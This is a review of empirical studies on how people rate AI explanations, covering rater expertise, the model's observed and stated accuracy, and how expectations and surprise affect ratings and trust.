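When the network was wrong, helpfulness ratings were 1.28 points lower for familiar digits but only 0.66 points lower for Kannada digits. People can mark an explanation down for a mistake only if they notice it, and they identified 77% of the mistakes with familiar digits but only 43% with Kannada digits. These percentages appear to leave out neutral answers. Ford and Keane suggest that people may call an explanation helpful simply because they can easily see that the answer is right.

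The overall gap between experts and novices therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Averaged over all 21 items, explanations of familiar digits scored only about 0.13 points higher than explanations of Kannada digits, because the two effects partly cancelled out. With the same ratings, explanations of Kannada digits would have scored higher on average if the network had been right less than about 35% of the time. This partial cancellation may also explain why the trust and satisfaction questionnaires, which participants filled in after each set of digits, showed no significant difference.

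The same method picked the three examples whether the network was right or wrong, so much of the 1.28-point drop probably reflects the network's mistakes rather than worse explanations. Experts notice more of those mistakes, but that doesn't make them better judges of the explanation itself. If a researcher recruits subject experts to get more careful ratings, their ratings may depend more on the model's accuracy than novices' ratings would.

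One weakness of the experiment is that Kannada digits might be harder to tell apart for reasons unrelated to familiarity. The researchers matched the two sets on a measure of image similarity, but testing people who read Kannada would be more convincing.

Written explanations show a similar pattern. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, ran four experiments with two imaginary apps. One app judged whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving, which most adults know something about, and the other judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. Each decision came with an explanation, for example that Elliot would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the explanation was helpful.

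In the first two experiments, the decisions and explanations were correct, and participants found the explanations more helpful when they were about alcohol. In the other two, both were incorrect, and participants found the explanations about alcohol less helpful. The people who marked down these incorrect explanations were right to do so.

Researchers can also give novices the knowledge they lack. Ford and Keane describe an experiment by Dikmen and Burns (2022) in which people with no expertise in investing used an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Those who were also told why each factor mattered made fewer risky investments and reported less trust in the AI. The experiment did not measure explanation ratings, but it suggests that knowledge itself can make people more critical. Experts may also be more sensitive to a system's first few answers, as Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) found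 when people used an AI to identify insects.

### Knowing about AI

The most detailed study of AI knowledge is the one by Ehsan and colleagues, who compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 crowd workers who said they knew nothing about AI or programming. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet while three robots crossed a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them:

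- The first gave reasons in everyday language.
- The second just stated each move, for example that it would move right.
- The third displayed unlabelled numbers, which were its estimates of how good each possible move was. It had learned these by trial and error and always chose the move with the highest number.

After watching each robot succeed and fail, participants ranked the three on five questions, such as how understandable their explanations were and how intelligent they seemed. The first robot did best overall, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked it.

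The students and crowd workers disagreed about the other two, the plain statements and the numbers. Across all five questions, the crowd workers' odds of ranking the plain statements higher were about twice the students' odds, while the students' odds of ranking the numbers higher were about twice the crowd workers'. On understandability alone, the students' odds of ranking the numbers higher were nearly nine times the crowd workers'.

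In a ranking, one robot can rise only if another falls. Since the groups ranked the first robot about equally, the students' preference for numbers and the crowd workers' preference for plain statements are the same finding. Rankings also can't show whether either group thought any explanation was good.

Few of the students worked out what the numbers meant, even though they had recently taken exams on this type of learning. As a group, they found the numbers harder to understand than the plain statements but still thought the robot that gave numbers was more intelligent. Many assumed the numbers would help in finding faults. Some crowd workers were impressed because the numbers made no sense to them. One, who did not understand the output, wrote, "I deemed it to be intelligent".

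Ehsan and colleagues call this unwarranted faith in numbers, which seems a fair description of how people reasoned. But the robot did use the numbers to choose its moves. The everyday reasons came from a translation model that had learned from human examples to produce plausible explanations. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, acknowledge that this technique gives up an accurate view of the decision-making in exchange for speed. The students were therefore more willing than the crowd workers to credit the more faithful explanation, although most of them couldn't read it and had no way of knowing it was faithful.

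Two smaller studies fit the common view that novices are easier to please, but neither adds much evidence. In the no-code study by Abarca and colleagues, novices gave higher ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant, and experts' answers varied more. The researchers compared the groups by splitting everyone's average score at the median, which discards most of the information about how far apart the scores were. Even a standard test that kept this information would, with ten people per group, have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. The result is therefore compatible with either no gap or a big one.

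Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, had people review loan applications with the help of an AI and reported that explanations influenced novices the most. The study had only 15 participants across four explanation conditions and three levels of familiarity with AI, or about one person per combination. The paper gives no figures for the claim about novices, so that claim should carry almost no weight.

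### Are people with AI experience more discerning or just more sceptical?

If people who know AI are harder to impress, they might also be better at telling good advice from bad. The evidence on this concerns reliance and doesn't directly measure ratings. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 283 people predicted whether university students would drop out, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. The table shows how often they switched when the AI disagreed with them.

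| | With AI experience | Without AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, participant initially right | 32.3% | 40.2% |
| AI right, participant initially wrong | 47.1% | 51.0% |

People with AI experience were misled less often, but they also rejected more good advice. Greater scepticism alone could explain both differences. Better discernment would widen the gap between the two rows, which was 14.8 percentage points for people with AI experience and 10.8 for the rest. This 4-point advantage is small, and the researchers did not test whether it could be due to chance.

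The difference was much clearer for text explanations. These persuaded 76.7% of people without AI experience when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Among people with AI experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. But people with AI experience were not resistant to explanations in general, since bar charts misled them 59.0% of the time.

In the statistical model, AI experience had no significant effect on switching overall, but it significantly weakened the effect of text explanations. Subject knowledge had no significant effect either, but this is only weak evidence that subject expertise doesn't matter, because no participant had a job that would have made them an expert in student support.

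### How researchers measure expertise

Most studies ask people how much they know or how often they use something, which is easy to do but can produce misleading answers. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 crowd workers charts that explained AI models, with and without a written explanation by a language model. The added text increased self-rated understanding by 0.35 points and trust in the predictions by 0.26 points, both on 5-point scales.

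The researchers then checked whether experience changed these effects. The text raised trust more among people who said they often used AI, and less among people who said they often used tools for explaining AI. Either question could pass as a measure of AI expertise, so two researchers who each asked a different one would have reached opposite conclusions.

The answers are also hard to believe. In this sample, 59.4% of people said they used tools for explaining AI at least weekly, even though the researchers had excluded people with doctorates to avoid specialists. Many participants may have thought the question was about chatbots that explain things. In addition, 95.3% said they used AI at least weekly, so asking whether someone has experience with AI no longer distinguishes people very well.

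Self-reports can work better when the question is specific. In *ExPerT* (2026), 16 people rated a chatbot's answers to their own questions about chemistry, computer science or business. Their satisfaction averaged 4.01 when the chatbot adapted its answers to their self-reported expertise, and 3.98 when it used a program's estimate based on their questions and typing. Both scores were significantly higher than for unadapted answers. The chatbot was giving ordinary answers rather than explaining a model, but the result suggests that people's reports of expertise in their own subject were informative. It also supports the idea that novices and experts want different levels of detail.

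Occupation is easier to verify but is a coarse measure of expertise. In the drop-out study, none of the participants worked in student support, but 108 were students, who may know a good deal about why people leave university.

A test is the most direct measure of AI expertise, although it can miss practical skill. Ehsan and colleagues combined a knowledge test with self-rated knowledge and whether the person had ever taken an AI class, then kept only people at the two extremes. This makes a difference in ratings easier to detect, but the difference between typical users who know somewhat more or less about AI is probably smaller.

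### What else differs between the groups

Even with a perfect test, researchers can't randomly assign people to be experts. A comparison between experts and novices is therefore observational, and the groups may differ in age, motivation, how researchers recruited them, and much else. Any of these differences could be a confounder.

Ehsan and colleagues did more than most to limit other differences between the groups. Everyone was 25 or younger, the groups did not differ significantly in age or education, and all participants received $10. But one group came from a single university course and the other from a website for paid online tasks. The students may have taken the task more seriously, or chosen to study AI because they already liked numbers. The researchers describe the study as quasi-experimental and name familiarity with technology and use of AI as possible remaining confounders.

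Comparing which explanation each group prefers is less vulnerable to these problems than comparing their scores. Suppose that novices give a saliency map 5.5 out of 7 and a written justification 6.0, while experts give them 5.0 and 4.5. The experts' lower scores might only mean that they rate everything more strictly. But strictness can't easily explain why novices prefer the justification and experts prefer the map, so this difference is better evidence that their backgrounds matter. Rankings have the same advantage, because a strict rater can't rank every explanation low. A difference in preference could still come from age or motivation, however.

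Ford and Keane compared the same people on familiar and unfamiliar digits, which removes stable differences between people. This works because everyone in the study could read one set of digits and presumably not the other. This method can't show how a radiologist and a patient would rate the same explanation of a scan, because one person can't be both at once.

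## Does a more accurate model earn its explanations better ratings?

A more accurate model usually gets better ratings for its explanations. People rate explanations lower when the answers are wrong, and they say they understand a system less when it makes more mistakes. In two studies the drop was about as large for people who had no real explanation to rate, so much of it probably reflects their opinion of the answers. The effect is biggest when mistakes are easy to see, and much smaller among raters who were told to ignore them.

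This section is about *observed accuracy*, the share of correct outputs that people see while using a system. An accuracy figure announced beforehand can have its own effects.

### Better and worse systems

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to act as a company's social media administrator. Each participant labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not. They then labelled 15 "very similar" tweets, which were actually the same ones, with a classifier's prediction beside each. The three classifiers had been 97%, 76% and 3% accurate in tests, so a participant saw about one mistake, three or four mistakes, or almost nothing but mistakes.

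Some participants also saw highlights on the four words that mattered most to the verdict, others saw highlights on four random words, and the rest saw none. To check that the first kind of highlight was faithful, the researchers cut each tweet down to its highlighted words and ran the classifier again. It gave the same verdict at least 97% of the time with the most important words, and 72% to 77% of the time with the random words.

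Afterwards, participants rated how well they understood the system. The table shows the average of three items on a 5-point scale, from 286 valid cases in nine groups.

| | 97% accurate | 76% accurate | 3% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful highlights | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Random highlights | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| No highlights | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.9 |

With faithful highlights, understanding was 1.4 points lower for the worst classifier than for the best. With no highlights, it was 1.2 points lower, so most of the drop would probably have happened whatever the explanation looked like.

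Faithfulness made a clear difference only for the 76% classifier. With the best classifier, people who saw random highlights felt they understood it almost as well as people who saw faithful ones. With the worst classifier, both groups felt they understood it equally poorly. A researcher who had tested only the best or the worst classifier could easily have concluded that people don't care whether highlights are faithful.

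The worst classifier is the most informative of the three. The researchers trained it like the best one but swapped the labels, so it called offensive tweets harmless and vice versa. The two classifiers are equally predictable, since anyone who notices the pattern can predict the worst one's labels by reversing their own judgement. Yet on the same 5-point scale, people rated the worst classifier less predictable than the best, at 2.0 versus 3.0 with faithful highlights and 2.1 versus 3.2 with none. They seem to have rated whether the system did what it was supposed to do, even though the question was about predictability.

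A more accurate model may deserve better ratings for its explanations because it relies on more sensible features, and most studies can't separate this effect from that of accuracy itself. Swapping the labels also helps separate the two, because both classifiers probably relied on much the same words, such as insults. Their highlights would have looked alike, and the main difference was the prediction next to them. The comparison with the 76% classifier separates the effects less well, because that was a simpler kind of model.

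Participants also trusted the more accurate classifiers more. Without highlights, trust averaged 3.0, 2.6 and 2.0 for the three classifiers, from most to least accurate. Faithful highlights lowered trust in the best classifier to 2.7, but they seem to have made people more willing to follow its predictions. When that classifier was wrong and the participant had initially been right, participants switched to the wrong label 36% of the time with faithful highlights and 6% of the time without highlights. These percentages are rough because each participant had only about one chance to make such a switch.

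No company would release a classifier that is right 3% of the time, so the range that matters in practice is much narrower. When accuracy fell from 97% to 76%, understanding fell by only 0.1 points with faithful highlights, but by 0.4 with no highlights and 0.8 with random ones. If the 1.4-point drop over the full accuracy range were spread evenly, these 21 percentage points would account for about 0.3 points of it. With about 32 people per group, the study could easily have missed an effect of that size.

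*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports similar evidence from two experiments in which 349 people judged a classifier of handwritten digits. Satisfaction fell as errors rose in the first experiment, where the error rates were 3%, 30% and 60%, but not in the second, where they ranged only from 4% to 28%. Trust fell in both, so people evidently noticed the extra mistakes in the second experiment. Satisfaction questionnaires may be less sensitive to accuracy than trust questionnaires.

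### Right and wrong answers from one system

Ratings also change from one answer to the next. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) gave 136 people eight questions about short passages, each with an answer that supposedly came from an AI, and asked them to decide whether each answer was right. The researchers did not tell participants that half of the answers were wrong.

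Two control groups saw no explanations. The other groups each saw one of seven kinds, four of which highlighted words in the passage. Two of these four used highlights from different saliency methods, one used highlights made by earlier participants, and one marked only the answer where it appeared. The other three kinds were clarifications written by people, explanations written by ChatGPT, and sentences copied or paraphrased from the passage. After each question, participants rated the explanation's quality and helpfulness on 5-point scales.

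Explanations of right answers scored higher on both, whether they were highlights or text and whether people or machines had made them. Nobody told participants which answers were right, so they were reacting to what they could work out for themselves.

Pafla and colleagues conclude that the correctness of the model's answers affected ratings more than the kind of explanation did. Their statistical tests show much stronger evidence for an effect of correctness, but the study's design made that likely, because everyone saw both right and wrong answers while each kind of explanation had only 15 or 16 raters. The kind of explanation could still matter a great deal, since raters scored highlights made by people 1.2 points higher on helpfulness than highlights from integrated gradients.

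Participants rated highlights made by people above integrated gradients on quality only when the model's answer was right. When it was wrong, the different kinds of highlights scored about the same. Wrong answers may therefore hide real differences between methods rather than just lower every rating by the same amount, so a study with a very inaccurate model could miss a better method.

However, explanations of wrong answers may partly deserve their lower ratings. The explanations always supported the answer shown, so those for wrong answers defended something false. For the human-written ones, the researchers deliberately chose explanations by people who had misunderstood the passage. Wrong answers also took more time and mental effort to assess, which could lower ratings even if raters didn't think the explanation itself was worse.

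To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to pair both right and wrong answers with both good and bad explanations. Pafla and colleagues recommend this, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) proposes a similar experiment that varies the correctness of the AI and of its explanation separately. Papenmeier and colleagues ran a similar experiment at the level of whole systems, but their bad explanations were random words, and people could rate a fluent argument for a wrong answer quite differently.

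*Show me the evidence*, the fact-checking study, avoids part of the problem. One of its three groups received an "explanation" that only repeated the AI's verdict and certainty, which were already on the screen. This is close to a placebic explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how useful each explanation was to their decision.

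| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 5.47 | 4.76 | 0.71 |
| Reasons for the AI's certainty | 5.28 | 4.68 | 0.60 |
| Verdict and certainty repeated | 5.16 | 4.24 | 0.92 |

The usefulness rating of an explanation that only repeated the model's verdict fell by 0.92 points when the verdict was wrong, at least as much as the ratings of the other explanations. Since this sentence explained nothing even when the verdict was right, the participants who saw it were apparently rating the verdict.

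Across all three groups, ratings were 0.74 points higher when the AI was right. That is more than the 0.42-point difference between explanations that gave reasons for the verdict and those that offered only repetition. People also reported using the explanation in 55.5% of their decisions when the AI was right and 48.1% when it was wrong. The main weakness is that there were only eight claims, four with right verdicts and four with wrong ones, so some of the gap could come from the claims themselves.

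*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) gives a rough idea of how large 0.74 points is. Its participants also used a 7-point scale and gave 5.37 to strong explanations, 5.05 to spurious ones and 4.71 to random ones. The gap between strong and random explanations was 0.66. If the two studies are comparable at all, a wrong answer lowers an explanation's rating about as much as replacing a strong explanation with a random one.

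Usefulness ratings were lowest when the AI made a mistake, which is also a little odd. One participant in the fact-checking study wrote that reading the explanations sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic. An explanation that reveals an error is arguably more useful than one that accompanies a right answer the participant would have accepted anyway.

### Can raters ignore the mistakes?

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked raters to score whether an explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The instructions told raters to give higher scores for showing the reasons, whether or not the output was correct. Ratings did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect outputs.

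Ratings still tended to be lower when the model was less accurate, as usual. The table compares this drop with those in the fact-checking study and Ford and Keane's digit experiment, expressing each as a percentage of the rating scale's range.

| What people rated | Scale | Right | Wrong | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, familiar digits (Ford and Keane) | 1–5 | 4.77 | 3.49 | 32% |
| Helpfulness, Kannada digits (Ford and Keane) | 1–5 | 4.37 | 3.71 | 17% |
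| Usefulness, fact-checking (*Show me the evidence*) | 1–7 | 5.30 | 4.56 | 12% |
| Shows the reasons, income data (Hase and Bansal) | 1–7 | 5.09 | 4.64 | 8% |
| Shows the reasons, film reviews (Hase and Bansal) | 1–7 | 4.44 | 4.12 | 5% |

The result for income data looks borderline. The two averages differ by 0.45 points, and each has a margin of error of 0.27, a gap that would often count as significant. For film reviews the margins were 0.49 and 0.67, so the study could have missed a real drop of a whole point. It is therefore safer to conclude that the effect was smaller than usual than that there was none.

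Several features of the study could have made the effect smaller, including the instruction and the use of a question about reasons that doesn't mention usefulness. The sample was also unusual, consisting of 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics and had to pass a test of whether they understood the procedure. Their task was to predict what the model would do, and a wrong output is as informative for that as a right one. Pafla's participants, in contrast, had to decide whether to believe the answer.

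The researchers showed these students the correct answers, so failing to notice mistakes is not a good explanation. It is hard to say which feature mattered. None of these studies gave different instructions to otherwise identical groups, which would be a cheap and useful experiment.

### Correctness or agreement?

Raters usually know only whether an output matches their own answer, not whether it is correct, and researchers then record the match as correctness. In the tweet study, matching and being correct were almost the same thing, because participants had labelled the same tweets minutes earlier and the researchers had used only tweets on which every original annotator agreed.

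Raters are often wrong about whether an answer is correct. In the study by Pafla and colleagues, participants accepted 261 of the 544 wrong answers. *QED* (2020), which tested explanations for question answering, told its raters that half of the answers were wrong, but they still marked about 71% as correct.

If ratings depend only on whether the rater agrees with the answer, a wrong answer that the rater accepts should not lower the rating. The whole drop must then come from the 52% of cases in which people spotted the mistake, and the drop in those cases would have to be almost twice the average. Researchers could check this by comparing the ratings of wrong answers that raters accepted with the ratings of those they rejected, but Pafla and colleagues split the ratings only by whether the answer was actually correct.

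Ford and Keane's digit experiment fits this account. When the network was wrong, perceived correctness and helpfulness both fell roughly twice as far for familiar digits as for Kannada digits. If actual correctness alone mattered, helpfulness should have fallen equally for both. One experiment is limited evidence, but agreement, or at least believing that the answer is right, seems to explain a good part of the drop in helpfulness.

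Raters can also agree with an answer but not with the reasons given for it. Pafla and colleagues admit that when trying out their own saliency maps, they liked the ones that marked the words they would have chosen and were disappointed by the rest. A wrong answer often comes with unexpected reasons, so a rater can object to both, and we can't tell from a single score which objection affected it.

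Explanations can change whether people think an answer is right. In both experiments in *Play MNIST For Me!*, people who saw similar past cases as explanations judged the classifier's mistakes to be more correct than people who saw no explanations did. Perceived accuracy is then partly a mediator, because the explanation raises perceived accuracy, which raises the explanation's rating. A method that makes mistakes look reasonable could avoid the low ratings that a more revealing method would get, and correcting for actual accuracy would not remove this advantage.

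### How accuracy can pick the winner

In a hypothetical study, raters give every explanation 4.2 when the model is right and 2.7 when it is wrong, whichever method produced the explanation. Researchers test method A with a model that is 90% accurate and method B with one that is 60% accurate.

- Method A averages 0.9 × 4.2 + 0.1 × 2.7 = 4.05.
- Method B averages 0.6 × 4.2 + 0.4 × 2.7 = 3.60.

Method A's average rating is 0.45 points higher, and none of this difference comes from the explanations. In general, the false gap equals the difference in accuracy multiplied by the drop in rating for a wrong answer, here 0.3 × 1.5. If half of each method's answers were right, both would average 3.45.

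In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022), 75 people rated explanations from 15 question-answering models, and each person saw only one model's output. With this design, a model that answers better could easily get higher ratings for its explanations. On the questionnaire, participants also judged whether each answer was correct, so the researchers had some way to check for this effect.

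Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers solves the problem in the example, because the scores of 4.2 and 2.7 are the same for both methods. But a person who has watched a model fail 40% of the time may give lower ratings even to its right answers, and an average over equal numbers of each would still include that effect. Or one method may be better only when the model is right, as with the highlights in Pafla's study. Its lead then depends on the proportion of right answers, and there is no particular reason to treat 50% as the correct proportion.

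If ratings depend on whether raters agree with the model's answer, a more accurate model can get worse ratings. Suppose raters choose between two possible answers and are right 80% of the time. A 95% accurate model whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs will agree with them 77% of the time: 76% when both are right and 1% when both are wrong. An 80% accurate model that makes exactly the same mistakes as the raters will always agree with them. If explanations score 4.2 when raters agree with the answer and 2.7 when they disagree, the more accurate model's explanations average about 3.86 and the less accurate model's average 4.20.

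## What do expectations formed before use do to ratings?

Telling people that a model is accurate makes them trust and follow it more, and some of this effect remains after they see it perform worse than they were told. It is much less certain that they also rate its explanations higher, because few researchers have varied the announced accuracy and then asked about the explanations. Separately, surprise at a single output is associated with lower trust and changes which explanations people find useful.

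### Two kinds of expectation

A shopper who has heard that the fake-review detector is 95% accurate has a general expectation about the system. After reading the Tootlemania review and deciding that it is fake, the shopper also expects a specific output, "fake". If the detector labels the review "genuine", that violates the second expectation but not really the first, since a 95% accurate system is sometimes wrong.

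General expectations can come from experience with other AI products, the system's reputation, or its *stated accuracy*. Stated accuracy is the figure people are told, which may differ from the accuracy they see. An expectation about one output usually comes from the person's own view of the case, so it overlaps with prior belief. An *expectation violation* is a mismatch between what a person expected of the system and what it did.

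A general expectation probably affects ratings mostly through perceived accuracy (*A*) and trust (*T*), while an expectation about one output probably affects them mostly through agreement with prior belief (*B*). The measurement model from the first section therefore doesn't need a separate term for either kind of expectation.

### Assimilation and contrast

A high general expectation could raise or lower a rating. In *assimilation*, people interpret what they see in line with what they expected, so they read a vague explanation charitably when it comes from a system they expect to be excellent. In *contrast*, people react to the gap between what they expected and what they got, so the same explanation disappoints them and they rate it lower than they would have without the high expectation.

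Let *P* be the rating that the system's performance would earn by itself, and *E* the rating the person expected to give. Simple versions of the two mechanisms are:

assimilation: *R* = (1 − *w*)*P* + *wE*

contrast: *R* = *P* + *k*(*P* − *E*)

The table shows the ratings on a 7-point scale, assuming good performance and a high expectation are each worth 6, poor performance and a low expectation are each worth 3, and *w* and *k* are both 0.3.

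| | Assimilation | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Expected good, got good | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Expected poor, got good | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| Expected good, got poor | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Expected poor, got poor | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Better performance leads to higher ratings under both mechanisms, so varying performance alone can't distinguish them. A drop in ratings after a disappointment doesn't distinguish them either, because even under assimilation, someone who expected a 6 and saw performance worth a 3 would lower their rating to 3.9.

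Researchers can test the effect of expectations by comparing people who were told different things before seeing the same performance. Those who expected more should give higher ratings under assimilation and lower ratings under contrast. People may also overlook small gaps between expectation and performance but react against large ones, in which case an experiment with modest gaps would find only assimilation.

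### Stated accuracy and trust

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three large experiments that made this comparison. Participants read about real speed-dating encounters and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. After 20 of the 40 encounters, a screen showed participants their own accuracy and the model's.

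In the first experiment, the researchers told some people that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large set of earlier data, and told the rest nothing. Everyone saw exactly the same predictions, 80% of which were correct. (None of the stated figures was a lie. The researchers had built four models that really had these accuracies on other data but made identical predictions for the encounters in the experiment.)

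Before the feedback screen, participants told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the rest. Those told nothing about its accuracy behaved much like those told 60% or 70%. When participants first disagreed with the model, stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often they switched to its answer before the feedback, and 1.4% after. The share of variation in self-reported trust explained by stated accuracy also fell, from about 5% to under 1%.

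The other two experiments varied observed accuracy as well.

| Participants | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy | Did stated accuracy still matter after feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Yes, but less than before |
| 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% | No significant effect |
| | | 100% | Yes |
| 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Yes |

These results favor assimilation. Contrast predicts that people who were promised 90% accuracy and saw 55% would be the most disappointed, and so would follow the model less than people who were promised 50% and saw the same 55%. In the third experiment, they followed it more. The second experiment found no clear difference at 55%, perhaps because the two stated figures were closer together, but it also didn't find that people who were promised more followed the model less.

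In an exploratory analysis, Yin and colleagues found that people tended to increase their trust in the model if it had outperformed them, except when its observed accuracy was far below the stated figure. This exception is the one hint of disappointment, but it also fits assimilation, because trust that starts high has more room to fall.

Some of this assimilation is sensible use of evidence. Suppose a model got 90% of 500 test cases right and then 16 out of 20 new ones. If the new cases are like the old ones, the best estimate of its accuracy is 466 out of 520, or 89.6%. If the model had got 60% of the test cases right, the best estimate would be 60.8%. The 20 new cases should barely change anyone's estimate, but people gave them far more weight. That may also be reasonable, because a model often does worse on new data than it did in testing.

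People may not understand what an accuracy percentage means. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that familiar analogies made stated accuracy easier to understand, but better understanding did not necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately.

These findings concern trust and reliance. The speed-dating participants never saw an explanation, so the experiments can't show that a high stated accuracy improves explanation ratings.

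### The same explanations under two labels

In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making in Predictive Process Monitoring*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) told some of their 179 participants that a model was 96% accurate and the others that it was 63% accurate. Both groups used the same model, which was actually 85% accurate. Predictive process monitoring means forecasting how an ongoing business process will turn out, in this case a loan application.

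Each participant judged four applications before and after seeing an explanation. The AI was right about two and wrong about two. The explanation listed the most important features, gave an if-then rule, or was a counterfactual. The table shows the average change in the number of correct decisions out of four, and participants' satisfaction with the explanations on a 5-point scale. The paper does not label its pairs of satisfaction figures clearly, but they most likely belong to the 96% and 63% groups in that order.

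| Explanation | Change in correct decisions, told 96% | Change in correct decisions, told 63% | Satisfaction, told 96% | Satisfaction, told 63% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | +0.07 | +0.32 | 3.66 | 3.39 |
| Rule | −0.03 | +0.13 | 3.80 | 3.61 |
| Counterfactual | +0.15 | +0.45 | 3.41 | 3.19 |

If that reading is right, people were about 0.2 points less satisfied with the same explanations when they believed the model was less accurate, as assimilation predicts. This is the most direct evidence here on explanation ratings, but the paper reports no test of the difference, and with about 30 people per group it could easily be due to chance. The label didn't change the order of the three explanations. An expectation that shifts every rating equally makes scores hard to compare across studies, but it doesn't change which method is rated highest within one study.

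The explanations seem to have helped more when the model had the worse label. Chae and colleagues suggest that people who doubted the model examined the explanations more carefully. This is plausible but not well established. They tested each group separately, and only the gain from counterfactuals in the 63% group was significant. A gain that is significant in one group but not in the other doesn't show that the two gains differ. I calculated the difference between the two counterfactual gains from the published effect sizes. It is 0.30 with a standard error of about 0.19, so it could be due to chance.

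The label also had no detectable effect on how often people agreed with the AI before they saw an explanation. Both groups agreed about 3.3 times out of four. If the 63% label had made people more sceptical, the group that saw it should have agreed less often.

### What people expect when nobody tells them

Most studies of explanations don't tell participants how accurate the AI is, but participants still expect some level of accuracy. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) measured this expectation in an experiment on detecting lies. In the experiment, 545 people read transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person, and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw guesses from an AI (GPT-4) and could switch to them.

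The researchers selected transcripts so that the AI was right about one, two or three of the five. They told half the participants how accurate it was. The table shows the share of all guesses that participants changed to match the AI's.

| AI's real accuracy | Accuracy not disclosed | Accuracy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% |

Without disclosure, people relied on all three versions about equally, and those who used the 20% version ended up with 5 percentage points fewer correct answers than they had started with. When asked afterwards, people estimated on average that the AI had got about three out of five right, whichever version they had used. People with higher estimates had switched more often. Disclosure significantly reduced reliance on the two versions that were less accurate than people assumed, but not on the 60% version, which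 matched their estimate.

Expectations therefore still have an influence when researchers leave out the accuracy figure, because each participant keeps whatever assumption they started with. Researchers usually don't record these assumptions, and asking about them can change how participants behave. When Bhattacharya and colleagues asked extra groups for their estimates before showing them the AI's guesses, the average estimate was again about three out of five, but being asked changed how often people switched.

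The 60% estimate is not a reliable guide to what people expect of current language models. Participants knew only that the guesses came from an AI system, and the experiment used GPT-4, now several generations old. Since then, people have become far more used to language models and the models far more capable, so starting expectations are probably higher. Ratings of identical explanations might therefore differ between 2024 and 2026.

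### When one output is a surprise

A surprising output can lower trust in the whole system. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier examples. Kizilcec (2016) found that people trusted a peer-assessment system less when it gave them a lower grade than they expected, and de Zoeten and colleagues (2023) found something similar when a credit-scoring system unexpectedly refused credit. In both cases the surprise was also bad news, so people may have been reacting to the grade or the refusal itself rather than to the surprise.

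Hunsicker and colleagues avoided this problem by having people judge somebody else. In their study, 218 participants read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. An algorithm rated each applicant's suitability from 0% to 100%, and participants then gave their own rating. For three applicants, the algorithm's rating was accurate, meaning it matched the judgement of a small panel of graduate students in organizational psychology. For the other three, it was 40% too low.

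After each applicant, participants rated on 5-point scales how much they trusted the algorithm and whether it had returned a value they expected. Expectation violation averaged higher for inaccurate outputs than for accurate ones (3.36 vs. 2.74), and trust averaged lower (2.53 vs. 2.97).

The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect on trust passed through expectation violation. It multiplies two numbers:

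- Accurate outputs reduced expectation violation by 0.62 points.
- Each extra point of expectation violation went with 0.72 points less trust.

The product is 0.62 × 0.72 ≈ 0.45, which is essentially the whole 0.44-point effect. Expectation violation also accounted for the whole effect of accuracy on how competent the algorithm seemed, but for less than half of the effect on behaviour. Participants' ratings were 12.3 points further from the algorithm's when it was inaccurate, and expectation violation accounted for 5.3 of those points. The algorithm's rating was already on the screen when participants chose their own, so it may have pulled their ratings towards it even when they found it odd.

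This analysis shows that surprise and distrust went together, but it is weak evidence that surprise caused the distrust. The researchers randomized the order of accurate and inaccurate outputs, but they did not manipulate expectation violation, only measured it. Participants answered the questions about expectation and trust together, so someone annoyed with the algorithm could easily have marked it down on both.

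The mediation model also departed from the preregistration, the plan that researchers publish before collecting data. In the original plan, perceived competence was the mediator and expectation violation was another outcome. The researchers acknowledge that they changed the model while writing the paper, because the new order made more theoretical sense, so the result still needs a new test.

The study measured expectation violation with a single item, and participants could have read "a value that I expected" as either the value they predicted the algorithm would give or the value they thought was right. For example, after seeing two applicants rated far too low, a participant could expect the third rating to be too low as well, and so find it wrong but not surprising. If most participants meant the value they thought was right, the item measured disagreement with the output, and the finding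 is that people distrust an algorithm they disagree with.

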